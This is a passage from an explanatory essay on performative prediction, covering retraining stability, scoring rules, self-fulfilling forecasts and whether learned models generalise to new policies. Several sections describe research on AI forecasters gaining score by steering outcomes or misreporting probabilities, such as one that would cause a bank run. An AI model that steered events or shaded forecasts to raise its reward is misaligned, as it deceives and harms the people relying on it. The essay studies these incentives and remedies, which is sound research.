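When β and γ equal 1, this loss is the negative of a company's profit. Suppose the company makes θ thousand phones, up to a limit of one thousand, and sells them for z hundred dollars each. Making them costs θ²/2 hundred thousand dollars. People value the phone more if more people own one, so the price is z = 0.75θ. The company doesn't know this, so it treats the latest price as fixed and chooses the output that would be most profitable at that price.

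At first the company makes 1,000 phones, which sell at $75 each and cost $50,000 in total to make, for a profit of $25,000. At a price of $75, the most profitable output would be 750 phones, with an expected profit of about $28,100. The company cuts its output to 750, but the price then drops to $56.25 and the profit is about $14,100. It keeps cutting output in response to each new price. Each round multiplies output by 0.75, so output and profit both shrink towards zero. Zero is the least profitable output possible, but it is stable because nobody would pay for the phone if nobody owned one, and no company would make phones at a price of zero.

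The sensitivity here is 0.75, below the threshold of 1, so the convergence theorem applies. In Miller and colleagues' example, retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. A stable model is therefore close to an optimal one when predictions have a weak enough effect on the data. In the phone example, however, the bound is 1,500 phones and the company can make only 1,000, so the theorem doesn't narrow down how far apart the two models can be.

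### When the agent deploys a policy

An AI agent usually deploys a policy, which affects both the payoffs from its actions and the situations it meets next. For example, a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends performative prediction to this case by giving each policy its own rewards and its own probabilities of moving from one situation to another. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment that results from deploying it.

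They illustrate the difference between stable and optimal policies with an agent that has two actions and only one situation. Suppose the agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b. If it chooses a a quarter of the time, the reward is 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, with an average of 0.525. Retrained on these rewards, the agent always chooses b, which changes both rewards to 0.5. This policy is stable because switching to a would not increase the reward, but the agent now receives less than the average of 0.525 it received before retraining.

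An agent's expected reward is a straight-line function of how often it takes each action in each situation, so retraining can jump between extremes, as it did with the straight-line loss above. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtracted λ/2 times the sum of these squared frequencies from the reward. This penalty favours policies that spread their actions out. They proved that if λ is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity, retraining converges to a policy that is stable under the penalised reward.

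The λ that their proof requires can be nearly 2 million, even with only ten situations, sensitivities of 0.01, and rewards that lose 10% of their value with each step into the future. They tested much smaller values in a simulation where an agent guides a character across a grid to a goal, choosing its direction at each step. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 on an ordinary square and 0.5 on a dangerous one. Other simulated agents can overrule a move by majority vote, but each agent that intervenes loses 0.05 in reward. Every time the first agent retrains, the others adjust to its new policy.

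With λ at 1, retraining failed to converge when the others responded very abruptly to small differences in expected reward. When they responded more smoothly, it converged if λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it converge faster. Retraining also converged when the agent changed its policy only slightly in each round, but not when it took large steps. The others responded according to a fixed formula, so the experiment tests the mathematics and not how people respond.

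The agent may also have to learn about the new environment from its own experience, which covers only the policy it has just deployed. If that policy never takes some action, the agent can't tell from the data whether that action has become worthwhile. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for this case therefore assumes that the deployed policy sometimes takes each action that the best policy for the new environment would take.

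### Choosing among models at random

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show how to reach a form of stability without any assumption about the distribution map. They look for a stable mixture rather than a single stable model. A mixture is a set of models from which the agent picks one at random for each deployment. It is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

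Their result uses regret. If an agent deploys a sequence of models and records the data from each, its regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm chooses models so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model.

The proof uses the fact that each round's data come from the model deployed in that round. The average loss over T rounds therefore estimates the loss of an equal mixture of the models on its own data, with sampling errors that cancel out on average. The best single model would have lowered this average loss by the regret divided by T. That amount shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the mixture gets arbitrarily close to stability. This holds however the world responds, because the algorithm's guarantee covers even the worst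 possible response.

Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty repeat their chase every day, and the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0%. If it then repeats the latest result each day, its forecasts will alternate between 0% and 100% and be completely wrong every day, with a squared loss of 1. If it prints the average of all past results, its forecasts will be 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on, approaching 50%. After a hundred days, its average loss will be about 0.275. On the same results, any fixed forecast would have had an average loss of at least 0.25.

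Stability is a weak guarantee here. In this record, Holmes always gets off early after a forecast of exactly 50% and always rides to Dover after a forecast slightly below 50%. A reader who noticed this could predict him perfectly, but the mixture still counts as stable because the definition compares it only with single fixed forecasts.

Avoiding assumptions about the map is useful because decisions often depend on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. If the help works, two students with nearly the same prediction can have very different chances of graduating, so a slight change in the model may cause a sudden change in the data.

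They extend the result to several agents that influence the same data, such as competing navigation apps, and to data that depend on every model deployed so far. For example, a music service's earlier playlists may have shaped what its listeners now like. But they note that a stable solution can have the highest performative risk, and leave open which conditions on the map would make stable models optimal.

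### How this compares with Lucas's argument

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) treats the problem of predictions that influence outcomes as central to Lucas's critique. The two literatures describe the same practice, since the constant refitting Lucas noticed among forecasters is a form of retraining. The convergence theorem adds a condition under which the corrections to the model eventually stop. Even then, the model may be no better at comparing policies.

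In Kydland and Prescott's inflation example, 2% inflation is performatively stable, while zero inflation is performatively optimal but not stable. A government that repeatedly chose the best policy for people's current expectations would settle on 2% immediately and never find a reason in its data to change policy.

Lucas asked what would happen under policies that nobody had tried, and a model can be stable without predicting that. Suppose the shop's pricing agent has alternated discounts for some months, and takings have averaged $600 in full-price weeks and $1,330 in discount weeks. If it retrains on these averages, it will forecast $1,330 a week from discounting every week. It switches to that policy and takes $1,050. It retrains once more, forecasts $1,050, and is right from then on. This is the best policy in the example, but the agent can't tell, because its recent log contains no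 full-price weeks. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in general, checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that model produces, while checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce.

An agent that knew the whole distribution map could make that comparison. Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) as the result of an intervention that sets the model to θ, and they assume that the map doesn't change when the model does. That makes the map structural in Hurwicz's sense, for the set of models it covers. It has the same role as Lucas's θ(λ), which gives people's behaviour as a function of the government's rule. But Lucas wanted to derive this function from people's aims and expectations, while a distribution map can be a list of responses with no explanation.

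Miller and colleagues propose estimating the map first and then choosing the model that would be best if the estimate were exact. For the coin, two deployments are enough to estimate the map. If θ = 0 gives 70% heads when X is +1 and θ = 0.2 gives 74%, then μ and ε are both 0.2, and the optimal model is θ = 1/3. But this assumes that the effect of a prediction grows linearly. Suppose instead that it levels off and heads never come up more than 75% of the time. Both deployments would give the same results, but the model with θ = 1/3 would have a risk of 0.1944, which is worse than the stable model and slightly worse than the model trained before any deployment.

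The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whatever happened in between. The shop's customers don't behave like this, because they take a while to notice a pattern. Lucas's comparison of settled states also leaves out this delay. People may also look ahead, an objection that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon raised against Lucas. Loan applicants who expect a bank to replace its model next month may respond to the replacement as well as to the current model.

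An AI agent has an advantage over the governments that Lucas wrote about, because it may be able to deploy hundreds of models, while a government seldom changes its policy rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search method in which the agent, after each deployment, calculates how every other model would have done on the data it just collected. If it knows an upper limit on the sensitivity of the map, it can also calculate how far each model's true risk could be from that figure, and discard the models that can't be the best. But data from the models it has deployed can't establish this limit, because the response to a model it hasn't deployed could be much stronger.

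## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has reason to do

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain from steering as well as from learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two. Suppose that model φ is in use and a team replaces it with model θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. This part measures learning, and the part in brackets measures steering. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on the existing tosses from 0.1875 to 0.1944. But the new tosses are easier to predict, which takes off 0.0111 and leaves a risk of 0.1833.

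Steering can also make learning harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what an app's developer can learn about all potential users from existing users when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users do what the app predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so the predictions look accurate in the developer's data but are wrong for other potential users.

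### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a number of points that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster always expects the most points from reporting the probability that they actually believe. One example is the quadratic score. For a forecast p, it gives 1 − 2(1 − p)² points if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. When the real chance of the event is q, the expected score is

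1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q)

The first deduction is for error, and disappears if the forecast p equals the true probability q. The second is for the uncertainty of the event itself, and is largest when q is 50%. A weather forecaster can't change the chance of rain, so they can reduce only the first deduction, and they score best on average by reporting their honest estimate. A forecaster who can influence q also has a reason to make the event nearly certain or nearly impossible, because that reduces the second deduction.

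Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask what such a forecaster would report. Suppose that the real chance moves by α points for each point that the forecast moves. Raising the forecast slightly has two effects on the expected quadratic score:

- With the real chance held fixed, the score falls at a rate of 4(p − q).
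- The change in the real chance raises the score at a rate of 4α(p − ½).

At the best report these cancel, unless that report is 0% or 100%, so

p − q = α(p − ½)

The best report is therefore honest only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. In the coin example, α is 0.2 and the optimal forecast is 83.3%, so the gap should be 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points, which matches the actual 76.7% chance of heads. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general result for any smooth, strictly proper rule. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, even when exactly one fixed point exists, again leaving aside reports at the extremes.

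With the quadratic score, the gap between forecast and real chance can't exceed α/2, but that still allows large errors. Suppose α is 0.5 and 51% is the only forecast that would match the real chance. The forecaster scores best by reporting 100%, after which the event happens 75.5% of the time. The forecast is then more than 24 points too high, yet its expected score is only 0.51, compared with 0.50 for reporting 51%.

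### A forecast of a bank run

When several forecasts would come true, the scoring rule also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer some of them. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

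The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts comes true.

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Of the three honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score the same, though the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The 60% forecast scores much worse because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. If the AI can report any number, its best choice is to forecast a 100% chance of a run, because that brings a run closer to certainty than any low forecast brings it to impossibility. An AI that cares only about its score would therefore cause a run.

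### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For a forecast of a single event, a different scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p. The gap at the best report is then α × G′(p)/G″(p), where α is the influence of the forecast. If G(p) is e^(Kp), then G′(p)/G″(p) is 1/K for every p, so the gap is α/K. With α at 0.2 and K at 20, the forecaster's best report is within one percentage point of the true probability.

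But the curvature of G also determines how much the forecaster loses for an error. With K at 20, a small error at 75% lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much as the same error at 25%. An AI trained on such a score would have almost no reason to get the lower probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, which gets exponentially worse as the permitted gap shrinks. The rule also favours high probabilities, so in the bank example it would favour the 90% forecast. If it scored the probability of no run instead, it would favour the 10% forecast.

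When there are three or more outcomes and their real chances respond to the forecast with a given sensitivity, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between forecast and chances arbitrarily small in every case. The forecast can then be wrong in one direction while its influence moves the real chances in another, where honest forecasts score better. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the sensitivity, but the proven minimum is small, about 1.3% of the sensitivity.

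Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical error under the quadratic score by simulating forecasts of five outcomes with randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 simulations that finished, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. This is about the distance produced by putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. The responses were not estimates of how real people react to forecasts, so the simulations show only that noticeable errors don't require an unusual response.

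### A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen 30% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other number. The 1950s theorem guarantees a correct forecast only if outcomes change smoothly with the forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can get as close to calibration as desired, however outcomes respond, and gives an efficient method. Calibration here means passing a set of tests. Each test gives every case a weight, such as 1 for patients under 40 and 0 for the rest, and the forecaster passes if the weighted average error is close to zero.

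The method works like Farina and Perdomo's for finding stable mixtures, but it starts from an algorithm that passes all the tests in the long run, even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The forecaster runs this algorithm on real cases and saves the forecasting rule from each round. It then answers each new case with a saved rule picked at random. With 100 tests and a million rounds, Perdomo's bounds imply a 99% probability that every weighted average error is within about 2.2 percentage points of zero.

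A simple case shows how an algorithm can pass against such an opponent. Suppose the only test is whether forecasts are right on average. The algorithm keeps a running total of its errors, where each error is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) minus the forecast. It forecasts 100% when the total is positive and 0% when the total is negative, so the next error never has the same sign as the total. The square of the total therefore grows by at most 1 a round. After 10,000 rounds the total is within 100 of zero, which is an average error of at most one percentage point.

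Forecasts that are always 0% or 100% are useless, and stricter tests rule them out. To pass these tests, Perdomo uses an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. It gives more weight to past errors in similar cases with similar forecasts, and looks for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to tests with sharp boundaries, such as whether a forecast lies between 30% and 40%.

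A forecaster may pass very demanding tests and still tell people nothing. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no forecast can match the actual chance. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 50% and a slightly higher number. The event happens 51% of the time after the 50% forecast and 49% of the time after the higher one, so it happens half the time overall. The forecaster passes every test whose weights change smoothly with the forecast, because such tests give the two forecasts nearly the same weight. A test that counted only forecasts of exactly 50% would expose the error.

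This forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time, and no fixed forecast has a higher performative risk. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, so its risk would be 0.01. Perdomo also proves that, for events that either happen or don't, a forecaster that passes a suitable set of tests is performatively stable. This is therefore another case in which a stable solution is the worst one.

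Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. Oesterheld and colleagues think it is dangerous to give a forecaster a reason to make outcomes more certain. The example gives some support to Perdomo's view, because the calibrated forecaster is useless. It also gives some support to the concern about danger, because forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same low expected loss, yet nobody would be indifferent between them if the event were a heart attack. Perdomo notes that the loss can also include which outcomes people want, but then it measures more than accuracy.

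### When training leads to steering

A reason to steer outcomes has no effect unless training produces a forecaster that acts on it. Ordinary training doesn't calculate how a different forecast would have changed the recorded outcomes, so retraining in the coin example led to the stable model rather than the optimal one.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how easily this protection fails. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In another test, a learner chooses between cooperating and defecting. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a whole point off the next one. The researchers set the learner to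 maximise only the current reward, so it should defect.

Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner still adjusted only to current results, but those whose earlier choices had made their present task easier scored better and were less likely to be replaced.

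Q-learning, a common method, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for cooperating the round before. It credited that reward to its current choice. The imitator that opened a box made a similar mistake when it took its own choice as evidence of the prize.

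The researchers also simulated a news service that learns to predict which articles people will click on. In this simulation, showing people an article increases their interest in similar ones, and people who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among learners with more than 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

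Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. All of this is early work with very small models, in environments the researchers designed to reward steering.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways that steering could arise without anyone training for it. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Or a model trained only on historical data might learn to pursue a high score in general, and start steering once it infers that its forecasts influence outcomes.

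That last possibility matters for the language models that researchers now train to forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model that forecast more accurately on ForecastBench than agents based on much larger models. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that training a model of the same size on prediction-market questions cut its calibration error by 31%. A model that can't affect the events in its training questions gets no practice in steering them. But good results on such questions can't show how the model would forecast if people acted on its forecasts.

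People who consult different language models may be getting much the same forecast, which affects how much influence those forecasts might have. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three major models have an average correlation of 0.77. It found no sign that human forecasters on an elite platform had shifted towards the models' errors, but its test had only a 23% chance of detecting such a shift. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting, even though the training didn't reward that change.

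### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose rewarding a forecaster only when nobody sees the forecast. On a small, random share of occasions, an automatic system hides the forecast and scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the forecast, but the forecaster gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, and it gains nothing by influencing readers.

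The drawback is that people act on a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict company profits. In their setup, if people read a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network forecasts 6 and the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. More training doesn't close this gap, because the network already predicts correctly what the company would make if nobody read the forecast. That kind of prediction may still be the right one for a warning, where people want to know what will happen if nobody acts on it.

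The forecaster also needs enough hidden forecasts to learn from. If the system hides one in a hundred, the forecaster gets one score for every hundred answers. When a forecast is hidden, people must also behave as the question assumes. For example, a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work can be scored only if doctors try the treatment without having seen the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests hiding forecasts only inside the model that the AI uses for planning. Nobody then has to withhold a real forecast, but the answers depend on how well that model represents what would happen if the forecasts were hidden.

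### Forecasts for each action, from competing forecasters

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. Each forecast assumes that its action is taken, so it can't affect the outcome it predicts by changing that choice. But the forecaster can now influence which action people choose. Hudson gives an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the better forecast. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and this scoring rule is also strictly proper. Honest forecasts lead to the better action and an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because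 the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome more predictable then helps all the forecasters equally, so none of them gains from it. Suppose one forecaster claims 20% for the better action, the other honestly says 50%, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The decision-maker takes the better action, and the dishonest forecaster finishes 0.22 behind.

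Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain by changing its forecasts alone. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The result still allows some error in forecasts about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, since nobody can score those forecasts. Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. When models were trained individually for accuracy, and the training accounted for their influence on the choice, their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all eight actions. Models trained to compete improved on both measures, and the decision-maker got better results.

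### Stability, and a choice among honest forecasts

A simpler remedy is to train for stability by repeatedly refitting the forecaster to the latest outcomes. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the ones that match the probabilities that result from making them, if the forecaster can report any probability. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prediction markets end up close to such forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price.

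The forecaster then has no reason to prefer one honest forecast over another. In the bank example, the starting forecast determines which one it settles on. A newspaper that starts below 60% and repeatedly publishes the latest chance of a run will approach 10%, and one that starts above 60% will approach 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is probably safer than letting the forecaster choose a forecast to improve its score, although a run would harm depositors just as much in either case.

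The newspaper could instead choose the honest forecast with the best consequences, which is 10%. To do this, it needs to know how depositors would respond to forecasts it has never published. Someone also has to judge which outcome is better, which is easy for a bank run but harder for an election. The newspaper must also choose only from the forecasts that come true. If its only aim were to prevent a run, it would do better to publish 1%, which is false but lowers the chance of a run to 8.1%.

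*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the forecaster answer with a set of values, under a rule that treats all self-fulfilling values alike. This prevents the forecaster from picking the self-fulfilling value that suits it, but an answer that included both 10% and 90% would be little help to a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money.

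## Whether a learned model can hold under a new policy

A pricing agent needs to know how customers would respond to discount rules it has never tried, just as the newspaper needs to know how depositors would respond to forecasts it has never published. Economists usually try to learn this from a structural model, whose equations somebody has to write down. Neural networks learn patterns from data without being given the equations, so perhaps a large enough network, with enough data, could learn the structure too.

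### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a result that seems to support this hope. If an agent chooses well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, someone who observes only its choices can work out an approximately correct causal model of that environment. Such a model is a diagram of which variables directly affect which, with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Since the agent's choices contain this information, the agent must have learned it in some form, even if nobody designed it to hold a causal model.

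The theorem covers interventions that set or shift a variable regardless of the others, and random mixtures of these. Regret is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible after the change. If regret is always zero, the observer can recover the causal model exactly. If regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find good policies after such changes.

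The proof derives probabilities from the points where the agent switches its choice. Suppose an agent orders stock for a street stall. Each week it chooses a large or small delivery, and earns $100 if the delivery suits the size of the crowd and nothing otherwise. An observer wants to know how likely a small crowd is when there is no street festival.

1. The observer tells the agent that the city has cancelled this week's festival. The agent orders a small delivery.
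2. The observer tells it instead that coaches are certain to bring a large crowd. It orders a large delivery.
3. The observer tells it that the first event will happen with probability q and the second otherwise, and varies q until the order switches.

If the chance of no festival is q and the chance of a small crowd without a festival is s, a small delivery is right with probability qs and a large one with probability 1 − qs. The best choice therefore switches where qs is one half. If the agent's order switches at q = 62.5%, s must be 80%.

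By the same method, the observer might learn from the size of deliveries that a large crowd has a 90% chance when a festival is certain and a 20% chance without one, so festivals bring crowds. If the observer then leaves the festival to chance and finds, again from the deliveries, that a large crowd has a 27% chance overall, festivals must happen one week in ten, provided that nothing else affects both festivals and crowds. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains why the method can reveal so much. To keep its reward high after every change, the agent must have learned how the direct causes of the reward work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

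The observer's estimate of s is less precise if the agent has some regret. If the agent's choices can cost it up to $5 a week compared with the best ones, the switch could come anywhere between q = 59% and q = 66%, and the estimate could be anything from 76% to 84%.

Some of the theorem's conditions are mild. The best action must depend on what the environment is like, and the only exceptions are environments where the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. The agent must also choose well after every such intervention on every variable that matters, which is a demanding condition. A pricing agent that does well under the manager's lottery, and would do well under a few similar ones, is far from meeting it.

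The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce an agent of this kind. Richens and Everitt use it to derive a limit on training. If two causal models fit the training data equally well but require different choices after an intervention, no learning method can guarantee a good choice. In the festival shop's log, for example, either the discounts or the festivals could have attracted the extra buyers. Training a larger network on the same log would not help determine which. A network also trained on text about street festivals might guess correctly, but it would be using information from outside the log.

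### When the decision affects the environment

The 2024 theorem applies only if the agent's decision doesn't influence any other variable that the reward depends on. The stall meets this condition, because the size of the delivery doesn't affect the size of the crowd. The shop doesn't meet it, because its discounts affect how many customers wait, which in turn affects its takings. Richens and Everitt say that most control problems fall outside their theorem for this reason, although they expected that someone could extend it.

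Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove such an extension. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, also from 2025, states that their method in this setting requires an optimal agent and an observer who already knows how each variable that the decision directly affects will respond to it. In one example, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler, and the observer must know in advance how likely the grass is to be wet with the sprinkler on and with it off. The method can then recover other facts, such as the chance of rain in each month.

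For the shop, meeting this condition requires already knowing most of the answer. If the agent is deciding which discount rule to follow, the number of customers who wait is a direct effect of that decision, and the agent failed to predict it. The diagram could instead show the rule affecting customers' beliefs, and those beliefs affecting whether they wait. The method might then recover how beliefs affect waiting, but the observer would still have to know how the rule affects beliefs.

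### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies a different ability, reaching many goals in a single environment. Here the agent's actions do affect what happens next. The researchers use the agent's choices to recover the probability that each action leads from one state of the environment to another.

Their method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, to estimate how often a warehouse robot's grip succeeds, an observer could ask it to try 100 times and commit at the start to either at most k successes or more than k. As the observer varies k, the robot's choice switches close to the expected number of successes.

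If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The agent's chance of reaching a goal is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Take a probability of one half:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Largest error if δ is 10% | Largest error if δ is 50% |
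|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 points | 32 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |

Even an agent that does only half as well as possible must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, if its goals are long enough. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the error. The average error was low anyway, and it fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

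The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue the next step. An observer can't recover any probabilities from their choices, because these agents need to know only which next action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

Reaching new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If two variables change together within a single step, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which affects the other. But if someone intervenes on one of the variables, the agent does need to know this.

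The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that the probabilities never change. If the shop's state is just this week's price, the second assumption fails, because the chance that a patient customer buys depends on what discount rule the customer thinks the shop follows. Including customers' beliefs in the state would make the probabilities constant, but the first assumption would then fail because the agent can't see those beliefs. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Reliable signs announcing next week's price would bring the shop closer to the theorem's conditions, because the agent would then know what customers expect.

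### A transformer in a simulated economy

An agent that doesn't meet these conditions could still forecast usefully under a new policy. Gupta and Imas, in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on data from a simulated New Keynesian economy, a standard kind of structural model in which people look ahead. They then had it forecast output, inflation and the interest rate in versions of the economy with settings that weren't in its training data, including a new policy.

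Over 50 periods, the forecasts nearly matched the outcomes, though they were slightly too small at the extremes. Gupta and Imas also examined the response to a single shock, such as an unexpected change in policy. The transformer usually got the initial direction and rough size right, but its forecasts swung back and forth too much afterwards, sometimes showing a rise where there should have been a fall. A linear regression on past values, similar to the models Lucas criticised, had about ten times the transformer's mean squared error and greatly exaggerated the immediate effect of shocks.

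After readers commented on the post, Gupta and Imas added that the comparison had a flaw. The transformer received the settings of each economy and the shocks as inputs, while the regression had only past data. Part of the transformer's advantage may therefore come from having the policy as an input. In Lucas's notation, it received the rule λ, and it was trained on enough simulated economies to learn how behaviour, θ(λ), depends on λ. A real government would have to learn this relationship from one history, which covers a few rules.

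Gupta and Imas then ran a second test, in which the transformer was given only output, inflation and the interest rate. They compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates a system's hidden state and updates the estimate as data arrive. The transformer did substantially better. In a linear economy with normally distributed shocks, no method has a lower expected squared error than a Kalman filter with the correct equations. Gupta and Imas acknowledge that their filter's equations didn't match the simulation exactly. The result suggests that the transformer could infer useful facts about an economy from its recent history.

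However, a network that receives only these three series can detect a new policy only from its effects. Like the forecaster who refits the inflation line every year, it soon forecasts well under the new policy. A government that is still comparing policies has no data on the effects of a new policy.

The shop example suggests that a network would need data on a variety of discount rules to make the comparison in advance. Suppose a pricing agent had the logs of a thousand shops, each labelled with its discount rule. It could learn that shops that alternate their discounts take $965 on average, and a flexible network could make good estimates for rules that fall between those in the logs. But a bigger network couldn't replace variety in the data, because the agent would learn how customers respond to a rule by seeing different rules in use. The agent would also have to account for why each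 shop chose its rule. If shops with many patient customers avoid alternating, the logs will make alternation look better than it is.

Macroeconomists have few comparable economies to study, and a quarterly series seldom has more than a few hundred observations. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) addresses this shortage by generating millions of artificial data sets from a structural model and training a transformer on a mixture of these and real data. This may well improve forecasts, but what the network learns about untried policies comes mostly from the structural model, including any mistakes its builders made about how people form expectations.

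Based on their experiment, Gupta and Imas think transformers reduce the practical force of Lucas's critique for policies close to those in the training data, but don't eliminate it. They didn't test extreme policy changes or changes in how the economy works.

### Forecasting the effect of school grants

An older comparison used real families and a policy that was new to them. Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The grants were about a quarter of average household income. Between 1997 and 1999, the programme tested the grants in 320 villages chosen at random from 506. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used this experiment to test a structural model of how families decide about school. They used the model to forecast attendance among families who received the grant.

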